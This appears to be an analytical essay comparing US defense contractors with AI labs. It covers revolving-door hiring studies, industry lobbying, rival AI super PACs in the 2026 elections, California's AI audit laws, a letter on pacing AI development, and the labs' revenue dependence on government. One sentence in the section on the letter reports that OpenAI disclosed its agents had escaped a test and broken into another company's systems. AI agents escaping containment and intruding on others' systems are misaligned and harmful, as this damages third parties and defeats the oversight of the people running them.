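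Comparing the same companies across the two GAO audits is fairer, because both audits covered departures over six years and hiring over three. Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and General Dynamics together employed 688 former DoD senior and acquisition officials in 2006 and 829 in 2019, a rise of about a fifth. But the number of people who left such posts nearly tripled between the audits, from about 35,000 to 100,660, perhaps partly because GAO defined the posts more broadly. The three companies' share of those who left fell from about 2 percent to 0.8 percent, so whether the revolving door sped up or slowed down depends on whether one uses the number hired or the share.

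GAO's counts are better at showing where former officials go. In 2019, the five primes employed 1,304 of the 1,718 people, or about three-quarters. Five contractors that sold mainly commercial goods and services, such as medicines and package delivery, employed at most 88. The 1,718 made up about 0.11 percent of the 14 companies' combined workforce, although a company doesn't need many people to influence a contract.

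People who take jobs at contractors also don't necessarily do work related to their old government jobs. In the 2008 audit, GAO estimated that at least 422 of the 2,435 former officials could have been working on contracts run by their former agency or office, and at least nine on contracts they had personally overseen. GAO cautioned that each of these cases could have a proper justification, and it had not designed its data to identify violations. The 2021 audit did not examine whether people's new work was related to their old duties.

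POGO's *The Pentagon's Revolving Door Keeps Spinning* (2022) identified 36 officials who left for defense firms in 2021, but it relied on limited public information, so the count may be incomplete.

### Do hires lead to contracts?

The broadest study of contracts, Emery and Faccio's *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (2025), traced the careers of 420,153 people in top jobs at 12,869 firms between 2000 and 2018 to find who had previously worked at any of 187 federal agencies.

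Emery and Faccio compared each company's contracts with each agency, year by year. Their method filters out anything that affects a company's contracts with all agencies, such as a better product, and anything that affects its whole industry at one agency, such as a war. It also filters out lasting ties between a company and an agency. This leaves changes in a company's contracts with a particular agency around the time of a hire.

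When an official joined a company within two years of leaving an agency, the company's chance of winning a contract from that agency in a given year rose by 74 to 87 percent. If the chance had been 10 percent, it would rise to between 17 and 19 percent. Officials who joined more than two years after leaving brought no such increase. This suggests that companies benefit from the officials' knowledge or contacts, which lose value over time.

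The timing of contracts is less clear evidence against favors. A company was also 75 percent more likely to win a contract in the year before the official arrived, which is what favors would produce. Emery and Faccio suggest instead that companies may hire an official to help carry out a contract they have just won. They also found no link between these early contracts and presidential appointees, who have the most power to give favors. Both points are reasonable, but lower-ranking officials make many purchasing decisions, and they dominate GAO's counts.

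After a hire, companies were more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts, and the resulting price increases were 24 percent larger. A company can bid low to win a contract and then ask for more money, and someone who knows the agency's procedures can help. The increases were concentrated in simple contracts, where unforeseen problems should be rarer. *New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions*, the two economists' summary for general readers, puts the cost at nearly $30 billion from 2000 to 2018. That is about $1.6 billion a year across the whole government, while the DoD alone awards hundreds of billions of dollars in contracts every year.

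This cost seems separate from the effect of the 1990s mergers, because Carril and Duggan found that contract changes became rarer in the markets that mergers affected most. The cost also shows that know-how does not necessarily help the buyer, since a former official who understands the Air Force can use that knowledge to build a better radar or to charge more for the same one.

Emery and Faccio call their main findings descriptive. A company that decides to pursue Air Force work might hire a former Air Force official and prepare more bids at the same time, and the extra bids could explain its success. They tested several versions of this objection, including the possibility that growing companies do more of both, and the pattern held. But no test can rule out every reason a company's interest in one agency might change.

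Canayaz, Martinez and Ozsoylev reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Is the Revolving Door of Washington a Back Door to Excess Corporate Returns?* (2015). They found that the value of a company's contracts from an agency rose until the year before an official left the agency to join the company, and declined after the official arrived. In the three years before such hires, the companies' shares also beat those of other firms by 7.43 percent a year. One would expect this pattern if officials did favors for companies that later hired them.

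Their evidence deserves less weight. The paper had not been through peer review, and it covers an average of only 62 people at 45 listed companies each year, a much smaller sample than the other study's. It also draws on a list of people whose private jobs might let them influence policy, so it leaves out most ordinary acquisition staff. Favors could still be more common among the well-connected people on that list than among officials in general.

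Canayaz and colleagues also report that the gains were smaller under Presidents Clinton and Obama, when executive orders restricted these moves. They take this as evidence that the orders worked. But most of the comparison years were under George W. Bush, when the wars after September 2001 greatly increased defense contracts, so the orders may not explain the whole difference.

### Access or know-how?

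In *From D.C. to VC*, Eliet-Doillet (2025) studied more than 400 former officials who joined venture capital firms, which invest in start-ups and often sit on their boards. The law forbids senior officials to contact their former colleagues for a year after they leave, but they still know how their old offices work. Eliet-Doillet used this ban to distinguish the effect of access from the effect of know-how.

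Start-ups received almost no awards from the official's own former office until the ban expired, which suggests that access helped them win awards. But they received awards from other parts of the same department, and from other departments, during the ban, which suggests that know-how also helped. An ordinary delay in winning government work can't explain this pattern, because it would have delayed all the awards.

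To estimate the benefit, Eliet-Doillet used the federal shutdown of 2019, which pushed some officials to leave government for reasons unrelated to any start-up's prospects. Start-ups with a former official as lead investor or director received nearly $1 million more in federal awards over five years, compared with an average of only $0.26 million. The gains appeared mainly in companies that the investors chose after the official arrived, so the officials may have been better at spotting start-ups the government would want than at helping those already chosen.

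The job-market paper is unpublished, and an effect nearly four times the average is large enough to treat with caution. The paper also covers start-ups rather than prime contractors. A small company that has never sold to the government has much more to learn from a former official than Lockheed Martin does, so know-how probably matters more in her sample than among prime contractors.

### What investors think a connection is worth

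The closest thing to a study of defense alone is by Luechinger and Moser (2012), in *The Value of the Revolving Door*. They examined people in Senate-confirmed posts at the DoD under six administrations, and measured how share prices reacted when someone from a company joined the department or left it for a company. There were 85 such events in each direction. For each event they calculated an *abnormal return*, the part of a share's movement that the wider market doesn't explain:

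abnormal return = actual return – (α + β × market return)

α and β describe how the share normally moves with the market. If a share usually matches the market (α = 0 and β = 1) but rises 1.32 percent on a day when the market rises 0.5 percent, its abnormal return is 0.82 percent.

Luechinger and Moser found that when the government announced the appointment of someone from a company, the company's shares rose an average of 0.82 percent in one day. For a company worth $50 billion, that would be $410 million. The effect was larger for top posts and for less expected announcements. When a company hired a former DoD official, its shares rose an average of 0.79 percent, though this result is statistically weaker. Luechinger and Moser also checked dates without announcements and found no effect.

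Investors seem to think that having a former executive inside the DoD is worth at least as much to a company as having a former official on the payroll. They could have good reason to. James Roche, a former Northrop Grumman executive, made the final choice in the F-35 competition as Secretary of the Air Force, and Northrop Grumman was a main partner on the winning team. But that team may have had the better aircraft, and share prices reflect what investors expect, which may not happen.

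Longer-run studies find less benefit when executives go into government. Canayaz and colleagues found that the executives' former employers did no better than other firms. *Does the Revolving Door Swing Both Ways?* (Houston and Ferris, 2015) found lasting gains for companies that hired former politicians but none for companies whose managers entered politics. These results are compatible with a one-day jump in share price, because if investors price in a benefit on the day of the announcement, the shares will perform normally afterward.

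Luechinger and Moser later reported that political connections also increased the volume of procurement, but their sample includes any listed company tied to a DoD appointee, and many of these are not defense contractors. None of these studies isolates the effect of revolving-door hires on the prices the DoD pays its prime contractors.

### What the law forbids

Congress has tried to restrict these moves since at least the late 1800s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the "Revolving Door" in Cabinet Departments*. As GAO summarized them in 2021, the main rules for people leaving the DoD mostly limit what they may do in a new job and rarely stop them from taking it.

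| Who | What they may not do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Any former federal employee | Represent someone to the government on a contract or other specific matter they personally worked on | Life |
| Any former federal employee | Represent someone on a specific matter that was under their responsibility in their last year | Two years |
| Senior officials | Represent someone to their former agency in order to influence it, on any subject | One year |
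| Officials with certain roles on contracts above $10 million | Accept pay from that contractor | One year |
| Generals, admirals and civilian equivalents | Lobby on DoD matters, or help others lobby | One or two years, depending on rank |

The biggest gap in the rules is that a former official may generally advise a contractor behind the scenes on how to deal with the old agency, even about a contract the official used to run, as long as someone else contacts the agency and the advice reveals no confidential information. The lobbying ban in the last row is an exception. The ban on pay also has a gap, because an official who may not work for a contractor's missile division can join another division that makes something different.

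The government is also poorly equipped to detect violations. GAO learned of only a handful by former DoD personnel in the previous decade, but the DoD's inspector general does not track how many allegations it receives. Contractors often don't know which former officials they employ. Ten contractors reported employing 816 in the restricted categories, while GAO found 1,149 at the same companies. Since 2008 the DoD has had to keep a database of the ethics advice it gives departing officials, but POGO complains that the public can't see it and that inspectors have found it incomplete.

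Contractors must certify in their bids that their employees obey several of the older restrictions, but the rule did not cover the lobbying ban that Congress passed in 2017. GAO recommended that the DoD consider adding the ban, and the department began drafting a change within a week, according to the online summary of GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions*. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Defense Industry's Revolving Door* reports that nine of the 11 contractors that answered GAO's survey had a program to monitor the ban, but only six routinely asked applicants whether it applied to them.

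In one of GAO's cases, a product manager in the DoD's digital service sought a job at Amazon while he was working on a large cloud-computing contract, and made false statements about the job talks. The inspector general referred the case to the Justice Department, which declined to prosecute.

Rules for people who enter government from industry attract less attention. *Closing the Reverse Revolving Door* (Davis 2024) proposes new restrictions on contractors' employees who seek government jobs. Presidents have also added limits through ethics pledges for appointees, but a president can rescind these pledges at any time, as President Trump did with President Biden's on his first day back in office in January 2025.

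Stricter bans have drawbacks. GAO acknowledges that the DoD benefits when the people it deals with at contractors understand its procedures. Canayaz and colleagues, who found the most evidence of favors, concede that restrictions may deter good candidates from public service, and Eliet-Doillet warns that broad bans could keep start-ups from hiring people with skills they lack. The DoD lost much of its own expertise in the 1990s, so it has particular reason to worry about recruitment. These arguments are plausible, but none of the three sources measured how many people a ban would deter.

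A ban on contact is easier to defend than a ban on employment. In Eliet-Doillet's data, the contact ban cut off awards from the official's old office while awards from other offices continued, so it mostly blocked access without preventing the use of the official's know-how. It would not prevent the low-bid strategy that Emery and Faccio suspect, because a former official can plan that without contacting the old office.

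### People who move between AI labs and government

Paul Nakasone is the best-known official to join an AI lab. He ran the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command until February 2024, and joined OpenAI's board that June. It seems unlikely that the seat was a reward for favoring OpenAI while in office, because the company prohibited military use of its models until January 2024 and had little to sell him. OpenAI may have wanted his contacts, his knowledge of cyberattacks or his reputation, but we can't tell which from the appointment alone.

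Other officials took policy jobs. OpenAI hired Sasha Baker, a senior Pentagon policy official, to lead its national security policy. Anthropic hired Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which the government set up to test advanced models.

People have also moved into government. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the same institute in 2024. Michael Kratsios was a senior technology official at the DoD in the first Trump administration, then worked at Scale AI, and became the president's science adviser in 2025. Elon Musk led a federal cost-cutting effort in early 2025 while still running xAI. But the official President Trump put in charge of AI policy in October 2026 came from another government post.

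In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve and let them keep their company jobs. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief, joined a new unit, Detachment 201, as part-time advisers. Cooling-off laws do little here because they apply to people who have left government. The Army said it would keep the four away from decisions that could benefit their companies.

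There is no sign that a company needed to have an executive commissioned to win a contract. OpenAI won its prototype agreement with the DoD that month, but Google, Anthropic and xAI won theirs in July without an executive in the unit. xAI's Elon Musk, however, had left his government role only weeks before. The more realistic concern is that these advisers will influence what the Army thinks it needs. That influence would be hard to detect in contract records, since every AI company could benefit from it.

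Far fewer people are known to have moved between government and the labs than the 1,718 in GAO's audit, but the labs are also much smaller than the primes. If a lab with 5,000 employees hired recent senior and acquisition officials at the same 0.11 percent rate as the audited contractors, it would have five or six. So a handful of hires could make a lab as closely connected to government, for its size, as a typical large contractor.

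Defense contractors and AI labs seem to hire different kinds of former officials. The contractors mostly hire acquisition staff who know how to manage a program, while the labs' known hires come mainly from policy and intelligence. This may partly reflect what journalists notice, since a former contracting officer who joins a lab's sales team rarely makes the news, and none of the 14 companies in GAO's latest audit was an AI lab. But the difference also makes sense if the labs care about regulation as well as sales. Emery and Faccio found that after an agency markedly increased its restrictions on companies, those companies appointed 10 to 29 percent more of its former officials. If the same holds for AI, stricter rules would lead the labs to hire more former officials from the agencies that wrote them.

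Connections can also fail to protect a company. In February 2026 Anthropic added Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in the first Trump White House, to its board. The government declared the company a supply-chain risk the same month.

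## Do the firms lobby together?

Defense contractors lobby together on rules and budgets that affect them all, but against each other over which weapons the government buys. Their joint lobbying in the 1990s brought modest gains. Congress was more generous to individual weapons programs that employed workers in many states, such as the C-17 transport plane. People at OpenAI and Anthropic funded opposite sides of the 2026 elections, although by then both companies wanted outside checks on labs like themselves. Critics suspect those checks would mainly protect the two companies from competition.

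### When rivals want the same thing

Suppose a rule change would raise the profits of five equal contractors by $50 million in total, and lobbying for it would cost $20 million. No contractor would lobby alone, because its share of the gain is only $10 million. If all five split the cost, each would pay $4 million and come out ahead. But each would do better still by letting the other four pay, which economists call *free riding*.

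Mergers reduce this problem. If the five firms merged into two, each would gain $25 million and could profitably run the campaign alone. A concentrated industry should therefore lobby harder for its common interests. But the same firms have no common interest when the government is choosing between their fighters.

| Decision | Who gains | How rivals lobby |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the defense budget | Most contractors | Together |
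| Export rules | Firms with weapons to sell abroad | Together, until two of them court the same buyer |
| Repayment of costs | Firms with cost-based contracts | Together |
| Liability for accidents | Every maker of dangerous products | Together |
| Choice of weapon | The winner and its suppliers | Against each other |

In 1988, the Supreme Court gave defense contractors much of the liability protection they would want. It ruled that people injured by a design defect in military equipment generally can't sue its maker if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker disclosed the dangers it knew about. An AI lab that designs its own model and sells it to everyone would struggle to use that defense.

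Trade associations limit free riding by collecting dues for common campaigns. The Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), founded in 1919, represents the big contractors and many of their suppliers. It can't easily endorse one member's fighter over another's, so companies hire their own lobbyists, many of them former officials, for those contests.

Even a united industry can lose. In 2011 Congress passed a law that threatened automatic cuts to defense and other spending. The Aerospace Industries Association ran a national campaign against the cuts and commissioned a study that predicted about a million lost jobs from the defense cuts alone. The cuts took effect in March 2013 anyway.

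### What the contractors asked for in the 1990s

As orders from the DoD fell, contractors wanted to sell more weapons abroad. They complained that European governments helped foreign customers borrow money to buy European arms, while the US Export-Import Bank generally could not finance weapons. The industry asked the US government to guarantee loans to foreign customers buying American weapons. The government would then repay the loan if the customer did not, so banks could lend to risky customers at lower interest rates.

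Congress gave the contractors the law they had asked for, authorizing up to $15 billion in guarantees in the defense bill for fiscal year 1996. But it required fees high enough to cover the risk of default, so the guarantees offered little subsidy. By late 1998 the DoD had issued only one, worth about $17 million, for drones that Romania bought from AAI, a much smaller company than any of the primes.

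Martin Marietta and other firms that were buying rivals made a more valuable request when they asked the DoD to repay their restructuring costs, which it agreed to do in July 1993. Many buyers had money at stake, since the value of military mergers had grown from about $300 million in 1991 to $14.2 billion in 1993, according to Brookings. Paul Kaminski, who later ran acquisition at the DoD, described the payments as an incentive for the industry to become more efficient, according to the military news service DVIDS.

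The new rule helped any contractor that bought another, so the buyers had no reason to fight each other over it, but it brought them little extra money. They also could not prevent a decade of deep cuts to the defense budget, whose size mattered most to the industry. They would probably have done better if they had acted as a powerful bloc.

### Why merged firms kept their factories

Eugene Gholz and Harvey Sapolsky, both then at MIT, thought the real political contest was over individual factories. Their paper *Restructuring the U.S. Defense Industry* argues that the country still had far too much weapons capacity after the Cold War and blames "Congress's pork barrel instincts," its habit of buying things to please local voters.

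In most industries, a company that buys a competitor closes the weaker factory, but defense firms have less reason to. If a contractor owns two half-empty aircraft plants and Congress keeps ordering a few planes from each, closing one means giving up its orders. Much of the saving would also go to the government, because the price of many weapons depends on what they cost to make. The merger therefore changes who owns the plants without reducing their number.

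During the merger wave, Issues in Science and Technology's *Eliminating Excess Defense Production* counted seven production lines for military aircraft, six private yards building large warships, five helicopter companies that depended entirely on military orders and four missile makers. It called the argument that the mergers had already dealt with the excess "bogus". Contractors still employed almost 600,000 more people than in 1976, but 1976 was the lowest point of the Cold War, so the comparison makes the later figure look especially high.

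The firms appear to have closed some plants when they merged, since much of their restructuring money went to moving or disposing of buildings and equipment. The argument that they kept plants open is stronger for the final assembly of major weapons, where closing a line means ending a program that Congress has to fund.

Sapolsky and Gholz wrote in 1999 that "let the market decide" was a poor policy on mergers because the big firms had enough political leverage to prevent the market from deciding. But they denied that concentration threatened the DoD's efficiency. Carril and Duggan's later work supports them on costs but not on competition.

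Sapolsky later argued in The National Interest that the government has to pay to close old capacity because defense firms won't close it unprompted. On that view, "payoffs for layoffs" was sensible but bought too few closures. He also wanted the armed services to compete with one another and set contractors against each other, which would make a united industry less likely. Gholz (2015) thought politics had a place in defense because elected representatives should decide which wars to prepare for. He thought neither mergers nor tougher merger rules could make up for bad decisions by Congress.

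### Who wanted more C-17s?

The C-17 is a large Boeing transport plane for troops and equipment. The DoD had been willing to stop at 180 planes, but Congress kept adding more.

| Fiscal year | C-17s added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 10 | 190 |
| 2008 | 15 | 205 |
| 2009 | 8 | 213 |
| 2010 | 10 | 223 |

*Air Force C-17 Aircraft Procurement* (Gertler 2010) gives the final total, and the 43 extra planes match the Center for Public Integrity's count of unrequested planes. At more than $250 million each, they cost over $10 billion. Two presidents and the leaders of the committees that oversee the military opposed buying more, but the appropriations committees, which write the spending bills, provided the money. According to a National Guard report, a DoD budget official told Congress that these were planes "that we don't want or need" and warned that each would add training and maintenance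 costs.

Boeing made the economic case openly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a Boeing vice president said in 2009 that the program employed 30,000 people in 43 states and used 650 suppliers. The work was concentrated in California, Texas, Missouri and Connecticut.

Local jobs explain much of the support for the plane. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in 2009, 19 senators from both parties asked for 15 more planes instead of the eight in a House bill. Kit Bond, a Missouri Republican, and Barbara Boxer, a California Democrat, made the public appeal, though they agreed on little else. Missouri's other senator, the Republican Jim Talent, had earlier claimed credit for the ten planes added in fiscal year 2007, according to Defense Industry Daily. In November 2006 he lost his seat to Claire McCaskill, a Democrat, who represented the same workers and also came to support the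 program.

Jobs explain less well why the others signed. Up to 86 senators had a supplier in their state, but only 19 signed. The senators may also have thought the plane was worth buying. They pointed out that it could land on rough runways, and the country was fighting two wars. A Boeing official had said in 2007 that Air Force leaders wanted more C-17s but could not fit them into the budget, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Boeing had an obvious interest in saying so, but the services sometimes leave a popular item out of their budget request and rely on Congress to add it.

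The effects of jobs and lobbying are hard to separate because Boeing influenced the jobs. It chose many of the suppliers and told Congress where they were. It also spent its own money to keep the production line ready for orders that members of Congress had said they wanted. This made it easier to vote for more planes, since a no vote would now close a working factory. Most likely, members voted for the planes because of the jobs, and Boeing's efforts ensured that the planes could still be built. A firmer answer would require comparing programs with similar employment but different amounts of lobbying.

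The C-17 is poor evidence of contractors acting together. Boeing's suppliers benefited from the program, but Lockheed Martin had a contract to modernize the older C-5 transports, some of which the Air Force wanted to replace with C-17s.

AI labs would struggle to copy Boeing's approach. Their staff work in a few cities, and a data center employs few people once it is built. Data centers are also unpopular. A Gallup poll cited in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that 70 percent of Americans oppose having one in their area. A member of Congress could therefore lose votes by bringing in a data center, whereas keeping an aircraft factory open could win them.

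### Two AI campaigns, on opposite sides

The AI industry spent its election money on two rival networks of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and favors a light national framework in place of differing state rules. Public First launched a few months later to oppose it and supports stricter regulation. The results below come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit.

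| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna; investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei, other advocates of AI safety |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |
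| Race for New York's 12th district | $8 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Bores |

Neither side's money can be attributed simply to a company. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the Public First network, but Anthropic (2026) says the money is for public education and policy work and can't be used to influence any election. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* questions whether supporters of regulation had as much election money as assumed. The restriction matters less if Anthropic's gift pays for work that other donors would otherwise have funded, since those donors could then fund election work instead. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to the Public First network, with no such restriction reported.

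The networks fought hardest over Bores, a state legislator who had written New York's AI safety law. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that they spent $21.3 million on his June primary, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries. He lost, although his supporters in the Public First network outspent his opponents by almost two to one.

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 percent of their races and Public First's won 59 percent, but this is weak evidence of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. In one riskier race, Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina who lost a state that President Trump had won by 18 points.

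Winning candidates also don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose. Two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI will do society more harm than good, so politicians had good reason to distance themselves from the industry. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes the results as a rejection of Silicon Valley's biggest donors. But stopping a law takes less influence than passing one, since AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, as a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out.

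The campaign also divided OpenAI internally. After the Bores race, employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

Campaign Legal Center nevertheless treats AI developers and their investors as one small group that has given over $180 million to get the policies it prefers. They do share an interest in AI's growth, and both networks promote the technology. But their combined donations are a misleading measure of their common influence, because much of the money funded opposing sides of the same argument.

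### Where OpenAI and Anthropic agree

In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to avoid "a patchwork of state rules." A month later Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, a California bill that requires large developers to publish their safety plans. A year after that, OpenAI was supporting such laws too. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) endorsed four more California bills on OpenAI's behalf, including SB 813 and AB 1405, and said that recent gains in AI capabilities had changed the company's mind about some of them.

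AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029 and to meet independence rules. For example, an auditor can't assign someone to audit work they were responsible for at the company within the past year. SB 813 lets the state approve expert organizations to check AI systems. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, neither law requires developers to get an audit, but an audit can help a developer limit its liability if its AI causes harm.

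OpenAI's endorsement can't have done much to pass the bills, because the legislature had already approved them and Newsom signed both on the day OpenAI announced its support. Anthropic had argued in July for independent evaluation of the most dangerous models, so the two companies agreed on the principle behind the bills, which is much less than a joint campaign.

They also had opponents in their own industry. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about state rules a year earlier.

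The other sign of agreement is "Pacing the Frontier," a letter published on July 28, 2026. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. A first-day copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. They signed as individuals, so the letter shows what many employees think but does not commit any company.

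The companies still disagree about freely downloadable open models. OpenAI signed a public letter supporting them that summer. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic had not signed and that Amodei had published a separate statement, which stressed the dangers of misuse but denied that Anthropic wanted a ban.

### Capture or public interest?

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to regulate it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new major airline. The article argues that Anthropic and OpenAI want the same protection from new competitors. An audit costs about the same for a large company as for a small one, so a $10 million audit takes 0.1 percent of a large company's $10 billion revenue but 20 percent of a smaller company's $50 million.

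OpenAI answers that federal rules should cover only the few well-funded labs with the most capable models. That would spare start-ups and leave the burden on the companies asking for the rules. The critics still have a point about a challenger just reaching the frontier, which would face the full cost of the rules before it had an established lab's income.

Townhall also complains that Amodei wants audits but says nothing about product liability, which would cost Anthropic more if its models did harm. The California laws give this complaint some support. If an audit helps a company in court, the company supports audits partly to gain legal protection, much as approved specifications protect a defense contractor. The auditors' independence is also in doubt. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over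 five years to act as an evaluator, and most auditors would find it hard to be harsh to a client of that size.

Defenders of the letter start with the pressure that rival labs put on each other. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, everyone would be better off if all of them held back, but each gains by going ahead whatever the others do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies this to the labs. A lab that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful one, so a pause works only if someone can check that the others have paused too. The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems, which gave the signers a reason for alarm unrelated to market share. One watchdog quoted by Nolan thought agreement among such bitter rivals was itself a warning.

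David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House AI adviser, replied that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down whenever they liked. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints his post, in which he calls them a duopoly and tells them to stop pretending that antitrust law must be suspended "so you can form a cartel." He is right that either company can pause alone, as OpenAI had already done with some of its training. But he also says the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is for the two to agree not to, and competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law. That is why Amodei wanted the government to mediate such talks or at least make them possible.

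Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, though they accept that safety talks could take place under the right structure. The scope of any exemption would be better evidence of the labs' motives than the letter. To protect the public, the labs might need to share test results and agree on when to pause training, but they would not need to discuss prices, customers or which government contracts to bid for.

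## Do AI labs depend on the government as defense contractors do?

The labs can risk disputes with the government partly because they earn so little from it. Lockheed Martin gets nearly three-quarters of its sales from the US government, while Anthropic, the first stand-alone AI lab to publish its accounts, probably gets about 1 percent or less. The government influences the labs mainly through its power over exports and other permissions, and its influence would grow if private investors stopped paying for data centers.

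### Shares of revenue

The US government provided 72 percent of Lockheed Martin's sales in 2025, including 63 percent from the DoD, according to PolicyRisk's *What Lockheed Martin Corporation told the SEC could break it*, a summary of the company's annual report. Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*, which reproduces the report for 2024, gives 73 and 65 percent. Dubach's figure of 92.5 percent is much higher, probably because it includes sales to the allied governments that Lockheed Martin's *Form 10-K* lists among its main customers. The 72 percent figure better measures dependence on the US government, although American weapons makers also need its approval to sell abroad.

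Lockheed Martin's total sales were $75.0 billion, according to Chomsky in *Lockheed Martin reports higher 2025 earnings, record backlog and strong cash flow*, and 72 percent of that is $54 billion. The Brennan Center's count of $76 billion in defense contracts is larger than the company's total sales, presumably because it measures contracts awarded, which bring in money over several years.

The other figures in the table are Dubach's.

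| Company | Government share of revenue | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | 72% (2025) | US government only |
| RTX | 55% | Government sales, possibly including foreign governments |
| Palantir | 53.7% (2025) | Government sales, about $2.4 billion |
| Boeing | 35.8% (2024) | Defense business, $23.9 billion |
| OpenAI | 5% | Government sales, no source given |
| Anthropic | 2% | Government sales, no source given |

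The 2 percent for Anthropic was plausible when Dubach wrote. In February 2026 the company's *run rate*, recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $14 billion, so 2 percent would be $280 million. According to AllMind AI's *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions*, Anthropic's executives told a court after the break with the DoD that they had expected more than $500 million in recurring public-sector revenue for 2026 and had cut the estimate to about $350 million. These amounts are 3.6 and 2.5 percent of the February run rate. The executives were suing over lost business, so they had no reason to understate it.

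By the autumn, the government's share of Anthropic's revenue was probably below 2 percent. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. The first six months brought in $16.3 billion, which leaves $16.9 billion for the third quarter, or about $68 billion a year. Government sales of $350 million would be 0.5 percent of that.

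Dubach's 5 percent for OpenAI is harder to believe. By his figures, OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13.1 billion, so 5 percent would be $655 million. The company's 2025 agreement with the DoD had a ceiling of $200 million. Even if the DoD had paid all of it that year, OpenAI would have needed $455 million from other government customers. Dubach also found OpenAI job ads for military salespeople, with sales targets of more than $2 million a year. OpenAI would need over 300 of them, each bringing in $2 million, to reach $655 million. Its classified work since February may have raised the share, but the company publishes no accounts that would show whether it has.

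The four labs' 2025 awards each had a $200 million ceiling. The next table assumes, generously, that the DoD paid the full amount within a year.

| Revenue | Amount | $200 million as a share | Quality of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | 1.5% | Dubach's figure, no published accounts |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | 4.4% | Annual accounts in its prospectus |
| Anthropic, run rate in February 2026 | $14 billion | 1.4% | Dubach's figure, unaudited |
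| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 times four | $68 billion | 0.3% | Calculated from unaudited interim figures |

Google and xAI belong to larger companies, so comparable figures for them are hard to separate out.

At its third-quarter revenue pace, Anthropic would need about $49 billion a year from the US government to depend on it as heavily as Lockheed Martin does. The DoD's entire 2026 request for autonomous systems, including drones, was $13.4 billion. In March, Dubach took the fact that this request nearly equaled Anthropic's annual revenue run rate as a sign of the military's influence. By October, the run rate was five times the request.

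### What losing the Pentagon cost Anthropic

Anthropic's break with the DoD in February 2026 tested what happens to a lab when the DoD stops buying. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that the executives saw hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk from DoD work alone, and several billion in total.

Most of the business the executives feared losing was with other customers. They thought that defense contractors and others who rely on the DoD might halve their spending on Claude or stop it altogether. According to AllMind AI, one customer had already paused a $15 million deal and another had halved a $10 million one. Two financial firms refused to sign contracts worth $80 million without the right to cancel them at will.

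None of this is visible in Anthropic's total revenue. In the second quarter the company had $11.56 billion in revenue and an operating profit of $974 million, its first in the six quarters covered by Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Revenue growth slowed to about 45 percent in the third quarter. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), attributes the slowdown to stronger competition and users' dislike of several Claude models, neither of which is related to the Pentagon.

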